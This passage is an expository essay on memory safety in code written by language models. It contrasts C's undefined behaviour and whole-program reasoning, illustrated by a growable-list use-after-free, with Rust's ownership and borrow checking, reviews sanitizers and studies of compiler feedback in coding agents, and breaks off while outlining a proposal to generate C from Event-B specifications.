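# Memory safety in AI-written code: whole-program correctness in C and ownership checks in Rust

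## Why a line of C can be safe or unsafe depending on distant code

A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text and source code to predict what comes next, and can therefore write programs on request. A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits, builds and tests code in repeated steps. Some of the code these systems write is in C, a language from the early 1970s in which the programmer manages memory by hand. A C program allocates a block of memory of a given size, stores the block's address in a variable called a pointer, and frees the block when it is no longer needed. The Linux kernel, OpenSSL and Git are written in C. Rust, first released in stable form in 2015, is designed for the same kind of software, but its compiler rejects many programs that could misuse memory.

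Mistakes in this bookkeeping account for about 70% of severe vulnerabilities in large C and C++ code bases, according to *Secure by Design* (Rebert and Kern, 2024), a report on Google's experience. The figure for Google's own servers is lower, 16 to 29%, partly because it also covers software in safer languages such as Go and Java. Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) point out in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* that a single faulty line among millions can give an attacker total control of a system.

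### Memory safety and undefined behaviour

A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory that it has no valid claim to at that moment. That will do as a working definition, though specialists argue about it. Many definitions are lists of forbidden errors, and Michael Hicks, whom a lecture at Aarhus University quotes, objected in 2014 that a list leaves out the idea that unifies its entries. The programmer matklad (2025), in *Memory Safety Is …*, adds that such lists describe the wrong kind of thing. Java programs dereference null pointers all the time, and no harm follows, because the Java system turns the event into an orderly error. On his account memory safety belongs to an implementation, meaning the compiler and supporting software that turn source code into a running program. An implementation is memory-safe if, for every program P and every behaviour B,

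B ∈ behaviours(compiled P) ⇒ B ∈ behaviours(source P) or B = crash.

This definition allows a buggy program to crash, but not to do anything that cannot be explained from its source code. The usual C compilers do not guarantee this, so a C program is safe only if it never makes a bad memory access.

An out-of-bounds access in C is undefined behaviour, which the C standard defines as behaviour "for which this document imposes no requirements". The compiler may assume that it never happens. Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft paper from the C committee's study group on the subject, gives the example of a five-item array `a` and the assignment `a[x] = 0`. C doesn't require a range check on every access because the checks would slow the program. The compiler can instead assume from the assignment that `x` lies between 0 and 4. It may then delete a later test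 for `x > 4`, provided the code that the test guards has no outwardly visible effect. Compilers can also remove checks that programmers wrote for safety, such as `if (x + 1 > x)` to guard against overflow. For signed integers, this condition can be false only after an overflow, which is itself undefined, so many compilers remove it.

Compilers preserve a program's meaning when they rearrange its instructions, a property that Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) treats as the foundation of modern programming. This doesn't hold once a program has undefined behaviour, because the program then has no defined meaning for the compiler to preserve.

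CMU SEI's *CC. Undefined Behavior* reproduces the list of undefined behaviours in C23, the current standard. Many of its 221 entries concern memory. Spatial memory errors are accesses outside the bounds of an object. For example, writing a ninth byte into an eight-byte buffer is a buffer overflow. Temporal memory errors are accesses to an object outside its lifetime. In a use-after-free, the program reads or writes through a pointer after releasing the memory, when the same bytes may hold something else. In a double free, it releases the same block twice, which may corrupt the allocator's records.

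A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes. Rebert and Kern leave races out of their definition of a rigorously memory-safe language, arguing that a race in Java cannot corrupt memory. In C, a data race is undefined behaviour, like other memory-safety errors.

### Local and global correctness

A piece of code, usually one function, is locally correct if it does what it should, given its stated inputs. A program is globally correct if its parts satisfy each other's assumptions, so that the whole behaves as it should. In *Local Reasoning for Global Properties*, Tratt writes that, in his experience, language models often write a single well-specified function better than he can, but often struggle when the code depends on understanding the whole program. He says this weakness may soon disappear. Programmers also struggle with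 global correctness, since a small edit in one place can cause a failure far away.

Memory safety limits how far away. Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce (2017), in *The Meaning of Memory Safety*, take the example of a procedure that decodes JPEG images in a program that also has a window object. If the decoder is in Java and has no path of references to the window, nobody needs to read it to know that it leaves the window alone. If it is in C, one buffer overflow in the decoder can overwrite the window. They propose to define memory safety by this kind of conclusion, and they prove a version of it for a small language with manual memory management, in which every bad access stops the program. Suppose that code c, started in state s₁, finishes in state s₁′. Add any separate memory s₂, and

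run(c, s₁ ∪ s₂) = s₁′ ∪ s₂,

apart from a renaming of memory blocks. The extra memory comes through untouched. C has no equivalent theorem, because a bad access in c can reach into s₂.

### A list with room for four items

A growable list shows the problem in a few lines. The list keeps its items in one block of memory and separately stores the number of items it has (`len`) and the number the block can hold (`cap`). When the block is full, the list's code calls the library function `realloc`, which supplies a larger block with the old contents copied in.

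```c
struct list { int *items; size_t len, cap; };

/* Returns a pointer to the first item of a non-empty list. */
int *list_first(struct list *l) { return &l->items[0]; }

/* Adds v at the end and makes room if needed.
   Returns 0, or -1 if memory runs out. */
int list_append(struct list *l, int v) {
    if (l->len == l->cap) {
        int *p = realloc(l->items, 2 * l->cap * sizeof *p);
        if (p == NULL) return -1;
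        l->items = p;
        l->cap *= 2;
    }
    l->items[l->len++] = v;
    return 0;
}

/* The caller, perhaps in another file: */
int *first = list_first(&l);
list_append(&l, 50);
printf("%d\n", *first);
```

Let the capacity be 4, let each integer take 4 bytes, and let the first item be 10.

| | List starts with 3 items | List starts with 4 items |
|---|---|---|
| Block before the append | 16 bytes, one slot free | 16 bytes, full |
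| Test `len == cap` | 3 ≠ 4, so no growth | 4 = 4, so the list grows |
| Call to `realloc` | none | requests 32 bytes |
| `first` after the append | valid | invalid, if `realloc` succeeds |
| Reading `*first` | gives 10 | undefined behaviour |

Both functions match their descriptions. `list_first` returns a pointer to the first item, and the pointer is valid when the function returns. `list_append` adds the value and makes room when needed. The caller uses a pointer it obtained properly. A reviewer who reads each function on its own, with its comment, will find nothing wrong, and a test with three items passes every time.

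The four-item case may well pass too. If there is free space after the old block, `realloc` can extend it in place, so `first` still holds the right address and the program prints 10. But any successful call makes the old pointer invalid, "even if reallocation was in-place", as the reference site cppreference notes. If `realloc` moves the block, the program reads memory it no longer owns, which may or may not still contain 10. If `realloc` fails for lack of memory, the old block survives and the read is valid.

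Some C developers find the rule needlessly strict. In *realloci()* (2025), a mailing-list discussion of a `realloc` variant that would work only in place, one participant argued that the standard should let programs correct old pointers by adding the distance between the old block and the new one. He wrote that this works on practical platforms and that only the standard makes it undefined. The change would not fix the caller above, which does not correct its pointer because it receives no indication that the block moved.

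The caller can also break without any change to its own text. Suppose the list originally had room for eight items and the program never stored more than six. The code is then safe. Months later someone working in another file cuts the initial capacity to four to save memory, which is a harmless edit by any local standard, and the `printf` line becomes a use-after-free. (Rust's compiler rejects the equivalent caller whatever the numbers are.)

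### What a C signature omits

A caller in another file normally sees only the function's signature (its declared name, inputs and output), which here is `int *list_first(struct list *l)`. The signature gives the types but doesn't show that the pointer is valid only until the next append, and the caller's safety depended on that. Function signatures in the C standard library leave out similar facts. Most of the following examples come from CMU SEI's copy of the C23 list.

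| What the signature omits | Example from the standard library |
|---|---|
| Who frees the memory | `getenv` and `malloc` both return plain pointers. The program must release what `malloc` returns and must never pass the result of `getenv` to `free`. |
| How long the pointer stays valid | The message that `strerror` returns lapses at the next call to `strerror`, or when the calling thread exits. |
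| How large the buffer is | `scanf` with `%s` needs an array big enough for whatever word arrives, plus a terminator. |
| Who else holds a pointer to it | `memcpy` requires that its source and destination do not overlap. |
| Which thread may use it | A sequence of `strtok` calls from different threads is undefined. |

C has some notation for these facts. A parameter written `int a[static 4]` means that the caller must provide at least four elements, and the keyword `restrict` means, roughly, that nothing else may touch the same data while the function uses it. But breaking either rule is undefined behaviour, which compilers are not required to report. *Ghosts and Demons* (Uecker, 2026), a status report from August 2026, counts 45 entries that the committee has voted to remove from the list of undefined behaviours in the next version of C. Lifetime errors and data races are not among them.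 They will need new annotations or a memory-safety mode that programmers switch on, because compilers cannot easily detect them without breaking compatibility with existing binaries.

In the meantime, projects record the missing facts in comments, function names and manuals, which compilers don't check. A careful author would add the comment "valid until the next append" to `list_first`. A function called `thing_create` usually has a partner called `thing_destroy`, and whoever calls the first is expected to call the second. The manual for CPython, the standard Python interpreter, labels the results of its C functions as "new" references, which the caller must release, or "borrowed" references, which the caller must not release.

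Documentation can also be incomplete, or wrong for the system the code runs on. In a discussion of the Linux manual page for `realloc`, *Adding a realloc() usage note to the malloc(3) manual page*, Eggert (2021) had to explain that after freeing a pointer, a program may not even copy it or compare it with null, let alone dereference it. The C standards committee (WG14)'s *Defect Report Summary for C11* records a worse case. On AIX and on glibc, the usual C library on Linux, `realloc(ptr, 0)` freed the block and returned null. On BSD systems, a null result meant that the call had failed and the block was still allocated. A caller that responded to null by freeing `ptr` was correct on BSD but committed a double free on Linux, even though `realloc` has the same signature on both. C23 settled the disagreement by making the zero-size call undefined.

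### Why a checker needs the whole program

The caller frees nothing itself, so a tool checking whether its `printf` line is safe has to examine `list_append`, find the call to `realloc`, and determine that an append may release the block that `first` points into. In a real program, the append might be four calls down, under a logging function in another file. The tool therefore has to determine, for every function, which memory that function may release and which pointers it may store for later, which requires examining the functions it calls in turn. Rebert and Kern describe the same burden for people, writing that the lifetime of heap objects, the blocks that a program requests as it runs, often depends on "complicated and subtle whole-program invariants".

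C compilers traditionally compile one source file at a time. Uecker notes that most implementations do not even check whether two files declare the same function with compatible types.

Mathematical proof runs into the same difficulty. In the older proof systems, as *Uniqueness is Separation* (2026) explains, every update to the heap obliges the prover to re-establish every known fact about the heap, including facts that have nothing to do with the update. Logicians call this the frame problem. Separation logic answers it with the frame rule:

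from {P} c {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} c {Q ∗ R}.

This rule means that if code c takes memory that satisfies P to memory that satisfies Q, then any fact R about separate memory still holds afterward. The symbol ∗ means that the two regions do not overlap. For the list, P has to include the block of items, since `list_append` may free it. The caller wants to keep the fact that `first` points to a live integer, but that fact is about the same block. The regions overlap, so the rule correctly does not apply. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues note that to use the rule on C, someone must first verify the individual memory accesses in c. That is a great deal of work for a large program.

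Automatic tools approximate instead of constructing the proof, mainly because of aliasing, where two pointers refer to the same memory. Suppose the caller takes `first` from list `a` and then appends to list `b`. This is safe if `a` and `b` are different lists, but may be fatal if they are two names for the same list. Which is true may depend on user input or on a table that another module filled an hour earlier, and no algorithm can determine it for every program. Tools commonly simplify the problem by treating all the blocks that one line of code allocates as a single block. Every list in the example gets its larger block from the same `realloc` line, so such a tool treats an append to any list as if it released the items of every list that has grown, and it warns about safe code. Tool designers can suppress warnings that the tool cannot confirm, but this also hides some real errors. A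 tool that does not track `len` and `cap` also cannot distinguish the three-item case from the four-item one.

Function pointers, variables that hold the address of a function to call, make this analysis harder. C programs use them for callbacks and plug-ins. If `list_append` ended with `l->on_change(l)`, a tool would need to find every function that any part of the program might have stored in `on_change`. That requires tracing values through memory and resolving aliases, which in turn depends on which functions run. Tools usually start from a rough answer and enlarge it until nothing changes, or assume that any function of the right type could be the target. Both methods include calls that never happen, and they may also miss some that do, such as calls to functions in a library loaded only at run time.

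The size of a codebase also limits how precisely a tool can analyze it. Google's C++ code, which uses the same kind of pointers as C, has on the order of a billion lines, a million source files and ten million pointer declarations, according to a presentation from the company (Google, 2025).

### What tests and sanitizers detect

Running the program removes the guesswork, because in an actual execution each pointer has one value at a time and each call goes to one target. But a run is evidence only about that run. An ordinary test is weak evidence even about its own run, because it only compares outputs, and the faulty caller can still print the correct output.

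Sanitizers deal with the second problem by adding checks to the compiled program that report memory errors on the paths that actually run. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012) built the best-known one, AddressSanitizer, at Google. Before each memory access, the instrumented program checks a "shadow" map in which one byte records the state of eight bytes of real memory. The tool surrounds objects with redzones, which are strips of memory that it marks as forbidden. Slides from the Linux Foundation (2013) show a local array of 328 bytes with 32 forbidden bytes before it and 56 after it, so a write just past the end triggers a report. The tool also replaces the memory allocator with one that marks freed blocks as forbidden and holds them in quarantine for a while before reusing them.

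This catches the bug in the four-item list. When the list grows, it releases its old 16-byte block into quarantine, so the read through `first` hits forbidden memory. The report shows the faulty read and where the program allocated and freed the block. Serebryany and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 73%, and the tool had already found more than 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser. Sanitizers have since become "a cornerstone of security testing" (Gorter and Giuffrida, *RangeSanitizer*, 2025). Svoboda observes that C programmers mostly use such tools during development, not as a safeguard in the software they ship.

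On the three-item list AddressSanitizer reports nothing, and rightly, because nothing goes wrong in that run.

AddressSanitizer misses some errors even on the paths that do run. Lecture slides from UC Riverside contrast two ways to define "out of bounds". A tool can record which object each pointer belongs to and check every access against that object, or it can check only whether the address is in use. AddressSanitizer does the second. In a block of four items, an access to `items[4]` falls in the redzone and is caught, but an access to `items[400]` may land in another live object and pass. AddressSanitizer can also miss the use of a stale pointer, because it quarantines freed blocks only temporarily. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference describe the quarantine in the Linux kernel's version as a first-in, first-out queue. Once a block has left the queue and the allocator has given it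 to a new object, the tool can't distinguish a stale pointer into the block from a valid one.

AddressSanitizer can also miss invalid reads in growable lists. After the append, the example list has five items in a block with room for eight. Reading `items[6]` returns garbage, but the tool accepts the read because it falls inside the block. According to the manual from LLVM, the compiler project that distributes AddressSanitizer, library authors can add calls that mark the unused space, but this is prone to false alarms. Detecting data races requires a different sanitizer.

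The larger limitation is that AddressSanitizer checks only the runs that the tests produce. One test might take `first` from a list of three, append, and read through the pointer. Another might append to a full list and check the contents through the list itself. Together they execute every line of both functions except the out-of-memory return, and both pass with AddressSanitizer switched on because neither holds a pointer while appending to a full list. Fuzzing, in which a tool automatically generates large numbers of inputs, tries far more combinations but can still miss the one that triggers the bug. Rebert and Kern cite CVE-2023-4863, a severe flaw in the WebP image library that attackers had used before a fix existed. Developers had fuzzed that code extensively, covering 97.55% of the file that contained the bug.

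## The case for ownership checks

Tratt, who has worked mainly in Rust since 2015, used to answer "probably not" when people asked whether AI would benefit from new kinds of programming languages, because models can already write almost any language. In a June 2026 essay, he argues instead that if models write good functions but fail to account for the rest of the program, a language can help by letting someone who has read only one function be sure of something about the whole program. He found an existing example in multi-threaded Rust.

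One expert rewrote the software that builds his website to use several threads, because the pauses in the single-threaded version had begun to annoy him. The change took him under five minutes, and the program ran correctly on the first try. In other languages he had given up on such programs, mostly because of data races. This is one anecdote about a small program, but he explains the result by Rust's rules rather than his own skill, so a reader can check the explanation step by step. The same rules determine what happens to the growable list.

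### Ownership, moves and automatic release

The bug in the C list needed two pointers to the same memory and a change made through one of them. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018), a mathematical study of Rust's type system, describes the language's central idea as keeping aliasing and mutation from occurring together at any location.

The first rule, ownership, is that each value has one owner, which is responsible for releasing it. Here `Vec<i32>` is Rust's standard growable array of 32-bit integers.

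```rust
fn consume(w: Vec<i32>) { }    // w goes out of scope: memory released

let v = vec![10, 11];
consume(v);
println!("{:?}", v);           // compile error: v has moved
```

The call copies only the array's small header, so for a moment `v` and `w` hold the same address. A C program that did this could free the block twice, or read it through `v` after `consume` had freed it. In Rust, passing the array by value moves its ownership to `consume`, and the compiler rejects any later use of `v`.

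Nothing in the example calls `free`. When an owner goes out of scope without having passed its value on, the compiler inserts a call to the value's cleanup code, `drop`. A type can define its own cleanup by implementing the trait `Drop` (a trait is a named ability that a type may have). Since a value has only one owner, only one such call releases it. Rust releases files, sockets and locks the same way. C++ also has automatic cleanup, but *Safe Systems Programming in Rust*, a 2021 overview by the RustBelt researchers, notes that Rust's compiler also prevents the program from using a resource after its cleanup.

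### Borrowing and lifetimes

Ownership alone would be inconvenient, because a function that appends a number to an array would have to take ownership of the array and then return it. Borrowing gives a function temporary access to a value through a reference, without owning it. A shared reference, written `&T`, permits reading, and any number of them may exist at once. An exclusive reference, written `&mut T`, also permits writing, but while it is in use, the program may not access the value in any other way.

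A shared reference in Rust guarantees more than `const` does in C. Jung and colleagues point out that a `const` pointer stops the current function from writing through it, but other functions can still change the data. The array behind a `&Vec<i32>` does not change until the borrow ends. A few library types relax this rule under controlled conditions. For example, a program can replace the contents of a `Cell` through a shared reference. This is safe because `Cell` gives out only copies of its contents, never a pointer to them.

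Every reference also has a lifetime, the part of the program during which it must stay valid. Programmers rarely write lifetimes out, because the compiler infers most of them inside functions and fills in the common patterns in signatures. A part of the compiler called the borrow checker enforces these rules.

### The growable list in Rust

This is the list from the previous section, with the lifetimes written out:

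```rust
struct List { items: Vec<i32> }

fn list_first<'a>(l: &'a List) -> &'a i32 { &l.items[0] }

fn list_append<'b>(l: &'b mut List, v: i32) { l.items.push(v); }

// The caller, perhaps in another file:
let first = list_first(&l);        // line 1
list_append(&mut l, 50);           // line 2
println!("{}", first);             // line 3
```

The compiler rejects line 2, and it needs only the two signatures to do so:

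1. In `list_first`, the same lifetime `'a` appears on the list that goes in and on the integer reference that comes out. The list therefore stays borrowed for as long as the program uses the result.
2. Line 3 uses `first`, so `'a` has to run from line 1 to line 3.
3. `list_append` asks for an exclusive reference, whose lifetime `'b` must cover at least the call on line 2.
4. An exclusive borrow may not overlap any other borrow of the same value. On line 2, `'a` and `'b` overlap.

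The Rust compiler's check does not depend on the list's capacity or on the fact that `push` sometimes moves the block. The later cut to the initial capacity that broke the C caller cannot break the Rust caller, because the Rust caller never compiled.

The compiler also checks each function body against its own signature, because a wrong signature would defeat the other checks. If `list_first` gave its result a lifetime unrelated to the list's, the compiler would reject `list_first` itself. The rule in the C comment, "valid until the next append", is now part of the type, so programmers can't forget to write it or let it go out of date.

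The same holds when the append is buried several calls down. The innermost function needs `&mut List`. Its caller can supply that only if it has exclusive access too, and so on upwards, so the requirement shows in every signature along the way. (A programmer can hide it by putting the list in a `RefCell`, which postpones the borrow check until the program runs. A conflict then causes a panic, an orderly failure that normally ends the thread.)

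The rule also rejects some code that would run safely, such as the caller when the list has three items and room for four. That caller is easy to fix, either by printing before appending or by copying the integer out with `let first = *list_first(&l)`. Other designs are harder to adapt. In a doubly linked list, each node has two neighbours pointing to it, which the basic rules don't allow if the program needs to change the nodes.

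### Threads

Tratt's main example concerns threads and uses two further traits. A type is `Send` if a program may move its values to another thread, and `Sync` if several threads may hold shared references to the same value. For most types, the compiler works out both traits from the type's parts.

| Type | What it is for | `Send` | `Sync` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Vec<i32>` | growable array | yes | yes |
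| `Rc<Vec<i32>>` | several owners in one thread | no | no |
| `Arc<Vec<i32>>` | several owners across threads | yes | yes |
| `RefCell<Vec<i32>>` | changes through shared references, in one thread | yes | no |
| `Mutex<Vec<i32>>` | changes from several threads, one at a time | yes | yes |

`Rc` counts its owners and releases the data when the count reaches zero. It updates the count with ordinary memory operations. If the count is 2 and two threads each add an owner at the same moment, both can read 2 and write 3, although there are now four owners. After three of them are gone, the count is zero and the program frees the data while the fourth is still using it. `Arc` avoids this with atomic updates, which are slower but which other threads cannot interrupt. According to *Safe Systems Programming in Rust*, the C++ equivalent uses atomic updates in any program that might have threads, because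 its designers considered a faster, single-threaded variant too risky. Rust can offer both because its compiler rejects code that shares an `Rc` between threads.

Tratt shows how with a function that takes any printable value and prints it from a new thread. Slightly adapted, it reads:

```rust
use std::{fmt::Debug, thread};

fn f<T: Debug>(x: T) {
    let worker = thread::spawn(move || println!("{:?}", x));
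    worker.join().unwrap();    // wait for the new thread to finish
}
```

The keyword `move` transfers ownership of `x` to the new thread. The compiler rejects `f` because `T` "cannot be sent between threads safely", even though the program only calls `f` with a plain array. It checks `f` against every type the signature allows, and that includes `Rc`. Tratt fixes this by adding `where T: Send + 'static`. The `'static` condition rules out values containing borrows that might expire while the thread is running. Now `f(Rc::new(vec![1, 2]))` fails to compile at the call, while the same line with `Arc` works. A reader can tell from the signature alone that calling `f` cannot cause a data race on `x`.

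To let two threads change the array, a Rust program has to wrap it in something like a `Mutex`, a lock that contains the data. In C, usually only a comment records which lock protects which array. The Rust program can reach the array only by taking the lock, which yields a guard, and no reference obtained through the guard can outlive the guard. When the guard goes out of scope, `drop` releases the lock.

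Ordinary static types don't prevent data races. Tratt notes that Haskell's type system does not by itself exclude them, though a less common language, Pony, does so without Rust's approach. Deadlocks, in which threads wait for each other forever, are still possible in Rust, but he finds them rarer and easier to debug than data races.

### From single functions to the whole program

A program consists of functions f₁ to fₙ with signatures S₁ to Sₙ. For each function, the compiler establishes

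S₁, …, Sₙ ⊢ bodyᵢ : Sᵢ,

which means that if every function keeps to its signature, then so does this one. That looks circular, since each function gets its clean bill on the assumption that the others deserve theirs. The way out is to think about time. Suppose a running program breaks the rules at some point, and take the very first violation. It happens in the body of some function, and until then every call had kept to its signature. But the check on that body already excluded a bad step under exactly those conditions, so there can be no first violation.

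This is why the borrow checker avoids the difficulties that C tools face. It never follows a call into another function's body. It does not need to find every function that a function pointer might hold, because the pointer's type includes a signature. Two arguments of type `&mut List` cannot refer to the same list, so the checker does not have to work out whether they alias. An edit to a function's body can make only that body fail the check. An edit to a signature may break callers, and the compiler then reports each broken caller, including those in files that the person or model making the edit never opened.

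The facts that a C signature leaves to comments mostly have a place in a Rust one:

| Fact | Where Rust puts it |
|---|---|
| Who frees the memory | A `Vec<i32>` passed by value brings the duty with it. A reference does not. |
| How long the pointer stays valid | The lifetime |
| How large the buffer is | A slice, `&[i32]`, carries its length, and the program checks each index against it as it runs. |
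| Who else can reach the data | Nobody during an `&mut`. During an `&`, perhaps others, who may read. |
| Which thread may use it | `Send` and `Sync` |

The third row is an exception. The compiler usually cannot prove that an index is in range, so an out-of-bounds access causes a panic at run time.

Jung and colleagues set out to prove that the argument holds for the actual language. They translated types into statements of separation logic, the system whose frame rule the C list could not satisfy. In this translation, owning an array means having a claim to its block of memory, separate from everything else the thread owns. They then proved that code that passes the type checker meets the contract expressed by its signature, and that a program that meets its contract never makes an invalid memory access or has a data race. The Coq proof assistant checked every step.

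Under the theorems, a program is safe if its only unsafe code is in libraries that have been proved safe. `Arc`, `Mutex` and even `Vec` contain unsafe blocks, marked regions where the programmer, not the compiler, must guarantee that certain operations are valid. For each such library, the method produces a statement that someone has to prove by hand. Jung and colleagues proved these statements for `Arc`, `Rc`, `Cell`, `RefCell`, `Mutex` and several others.

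A 2015 bug shows why the libraries need proofs, because it came from combining two pieces of library code that each seemed safe on their own. Rust's standard library then had a way to start a thread that borrowed data from its parent. It returned a guard whose `drop` made the parent wait until the thread had finished. But `Rc` lets a program build a cycle of values that keep one another alive, so that `drop` never runs. If the guard was in such a cycle, the parent could release data that the thread was still reading.

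The proof also concerns a model, λRust, rather than Rust itself. λRust resembles an internal form that the compiler uses, but it leaves out traits, the unwinding that follows a panic, automatic calls to `drop`, and the weaker atomic operations that `Arc` uses. Later work added the atomic operations, but in 2021 the model still lacked the trait system, which had already caused subtle soundness bugs. The list example depends on `Vec`, which fits the model, though Jung and colleagues had not implemented it. The proof doesn't rule out errors in the compiler's own code either. Still, the model was close enough to Rust to expose a mistake in the standard library, which allowed threads to share the guard of a lock around a `Cell` even though a `Cell` isn't safe to share.

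### Needless defensive checks

As evidence that models lack a global view, Tratt points to the defensive checks that cannot fail in much of their code. He distinguishes these from assertions, which record the programmer's belief that something is impossible by stopping the program if it happens. A defensive check lets the program carry on, and so records a doubt. In his typical example, a function returns early if its list is empty, although its only caller has already made sure that the list isn't.

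Such a check costs a little speed, and it may be wrong. Tratt has seen functions with names like `print_sum` that print nothing for an empty list, when the sum is zero. He worries more about later readers. A check tells them that both outcomes can occur. If a piece of code calls k functions in a row, and each of them either does its work or quietly skips it, the reader has to allow for up to

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ᵏ

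combinations. Ten checks suggest 1,024 states, and if none of the ten can fail, 1,023 of those are imaginary. The figure is a ceiling. Ten checks in a single function that each return at once give only eleven ways through it. But the next model to edit the code starts from the same misleading text, and may well add an eleventh check to be safe.

Types can make some of this doubt unnecessary. A Rust reference is never null and never points to freed memory, so a function that receives one need not test for either. A value that may be missing has the type `Option<T>`, and a plain `T` is always present. *How Rust's Compiler Catches What Coding Agents Get Wrong* (Love, 2025) gives the example of a function that transfers money. The function takes exclusive references to two accounts, `from` and `to`, and an amount of type `NonZeroU64`. It returns either a transaction identifier or an `InsufficientFunds`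 error. The amount cannot be zero, so no check is needed, and the result type shows how the transfer can fail. Love doesn't mention that the exclusive references also prevent `from` and `to` from being the same account object, which a careful C programmer would test for.

However, ownership doesn't prevent the needless length check in Tratt's example. Empty and non-empty arrays both have the type `Vec<i32>`, so a model without enough information about a function's callers can add the same check in Rust as in Python.

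### Compiler errors in an agent's loop

Rust's strict rules make it harder to write. An agent can cope with this if it learns from each rejection, and Rust's error messages are unusually informative. For a use after a move, the compiler shows where the value was created, where it moved and where it was used again, and it often suggests a repair. A segmentation fault, the crash that follows some bad memory accesses in C, reveals "almost nothing about the root cause", as Love puts it. AddressSanitizer's reports are far more helpful, but they depend on a test that triggers the bug, whereas the borrow checker examines every function on every build.

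*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a mistake that a model might make when asked to strip a header from a message. The code takes a reference to the header, deletes the header from the message, and then tests whether the header starts with "HIGH". As in the growable-list bug, the code takes a reference into a buffer and then changes the buffer. The Rust compiler reports both borrows and the line where they conflict, and copying the header first fixes the error. In C, if `memmove` closed the gap, the pointer would still point to live memory, but that memory would now hold the start of the message body. The program would test the wrong text, and AddressSanitizer would report nothing.

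They also measured how much compiler feedback helps. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.3 Codex and a small open model with 9 billion parameters, translated C libraries into Rust and wrote small tools that call recently changed library functions. In one condition, the models had no compiler. In a second, they received compiler messages after each complete attempt and could try again, up to 20 times for translations and 15 for tools. In a third, they also received messages while still writing, using a program that closes off unfinished code with placeholders so that the ordinary compiler can check it.

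| Average over models and tasks | No feedback | After each attempt | Also while writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that fails to compile | 65.9% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| Code that passes the tests | 26% | 60% | 63% |

The rise from 26% to 60% is the best evidence in this section that models can use a strict compiler's feedback. It is weaker evidence for ownership checks in particular, because most of the errors caught in the third condition were type errors. Plain type mismatches, which many languages detect, made up more than a third of the reports, and borrowing conflicts were among the rest. The experiment had no C condition for comparison. With feedback after each attempt, about a fifth of the outputs compiled but failed their tests.

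Long error reports can overwhelm a model. Reports on complete attempts averaged 13.8 messages, and those on translations sometimes contained several hundred, many of them caused by a single early mistake. Checking the code as it was being written reduced the average to 5.5.

*AdaTrans* (2026), which presents a tool for translating C to Rust, notes that the compiler reports a lifetime conflict, a kind of ownership error, where the violation occurs, which may be far from the design decision that caused it. A model given only the message tends to patch that spot, and its patches may conflict with one another. The tool therefore matches each kind of error to a repair strategy and adds an explanation of the rule to the prompt. The compiler also often suggests cloning, which means copying the data, but Tratt says that experienced Rust programmers are wary of this advice because it can ruin performance.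 An agent that always follows it will get its code to compile, but the program may be slow.

Practitioners who favour Rust for agents mostly point to the loop in which the compiler rejects faulty code and the agent revises it. Szoke (2026), in *Why Rust is the Ideal Language for Vibe-Coding*, a sponsored conference talk, contends that people put too much weight on how easily a model can write a language. Python and TypeScript readily accept a first draft, including its mistakes. His example is a counter that many concurrent tasks increment. A model uses `Rc<RefCell<i32>>`, the compiler rejects it because the type is not `Send`, and the agent then only has to find a type that is safe across threads, such as `Arc<Mutex<i32>>`. Engineers at GoDaddy, the web-hosting company, similarly call the compiler a "feedback engine" that narrows the range of programs an agent can get accepted. A speaker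 named Yuan, in a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2025), proposed also using the compiler's result as a reward when training models to write Rust.

Love and Szoke give no measurements, even for Szoke's claim that compiling is faster than having an AI review the code. Some compiler errors don't prevent a bug, because the borrow checker also rejects some safe programs, such as the list with three items.

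In *A Language For Agents*, Ronacher (2026) grants that agents do much better in a language they met often in training, which favours old languages such as C, but he still expects new ones to appear. Programmers discussing the post picked out his remark that agents "really like local reasoning", and one added that the largest gap he had found in models was their inability to see much of a system's implicit context. In a later post, *Fast and Hard Code*, Ronacher observes that people now ship Rust who might not have chosen it before, since an agent spares them the effort of learning it. This is little evidence about ownership, though, because he credits a new appetite for fast software and finds that Zig, which has no borrow checker, is benefiting as well. Willison (2026) does record a case where memory management was the deciding factor, when the developer of Bun, a JavaScript runtime, moved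 it from Zig to Rust.

### Tratt's reservations

Tratt does not think that languages matter very much in general. People have written plenty of good software in bad languages and vice versa, and nobody has convincingly isolated the effect of language by experiment. (Google's defect counts for Android are suggestive but not experimental.) He writes that making software that does what its users need takes empathy more than expertise in difficult language features. He also accepts Fred Brooks's old argument that most of the artificial obstacles in programming have already gone, so no single tool will bring another tenfold gain. Multi-threaded Rust surprised him because it was an exception.

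He grants that the premise about models may not last either, given how fast code generation improved in the past year. The case for ownership would then be less urgent, but perhaps still partly valid. He suggests that if people end up only reviewing what models write, they will still benefit from anything that lets them trust a function after reading just that function.

He also doubts how far the method extends. Programmers would like guarantees about performance, isolation between components, the release of resources and much else. Some of these guarantees would conflict, some would burden programmers more than they are worth, and some are beyond what any language can provide. Experimental features might cover a few more. Effect systems, for example, show in a function's type whether it performs input or output. But none of these features has been tried on Rust's scale. Rust itself does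 not guarantee the release of resources. The compiler accepts a program in which two `Rc` values point to each other, which keeps both reference counts above zero, so `drop` never runs for either.

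## The case for keeping C and checking it by other means

Rust's rules guard against mistakes that people make with pointers, so the rules may lose some of their purpose once people stop writing the code. Stephen Ramsay raised this possibility in a December 2025 essay about "vibe coding", which means asking a model for a program and accepting the result without studying it. BSSw's *If You're Going to Vibe Code, Why Not Do It in C?*, a notice of the essay on a site for scientific programmers, summarizes his reasoning. Programming languages are for people, who have spent decades moving away from the machine's language, so the choice of language may not matter if a model writes the program and nobody reads it.

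That is a fair point about features that make code pleasant to read and write. But Rust's compiler also rejects faulty programs, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Anyone who chooses C instead needs another way to check the code.

### Keller's proposal: prove a specification, then generate C

Rochus Keller, in *Why Rust solves a Problem we no longer have*, would use mathematical proof. He calls the borrow checker and lifetimes "seatbelts for a biological brain", and he notes that Rust programmers take them off anyway when they write unsafe blocks for drivers and kernels. His agents would write specifications in Event-B, a notation for systems that change state, and treat the code as a by-product:

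1. A person states the goal in ordinary language.
2. An agent turns it into variables, invariants (conditions that must always hold) and events that change the variables.
3. A second model paraphrases the specification in restricted English, and the person compares the paraphrase with the original goal.
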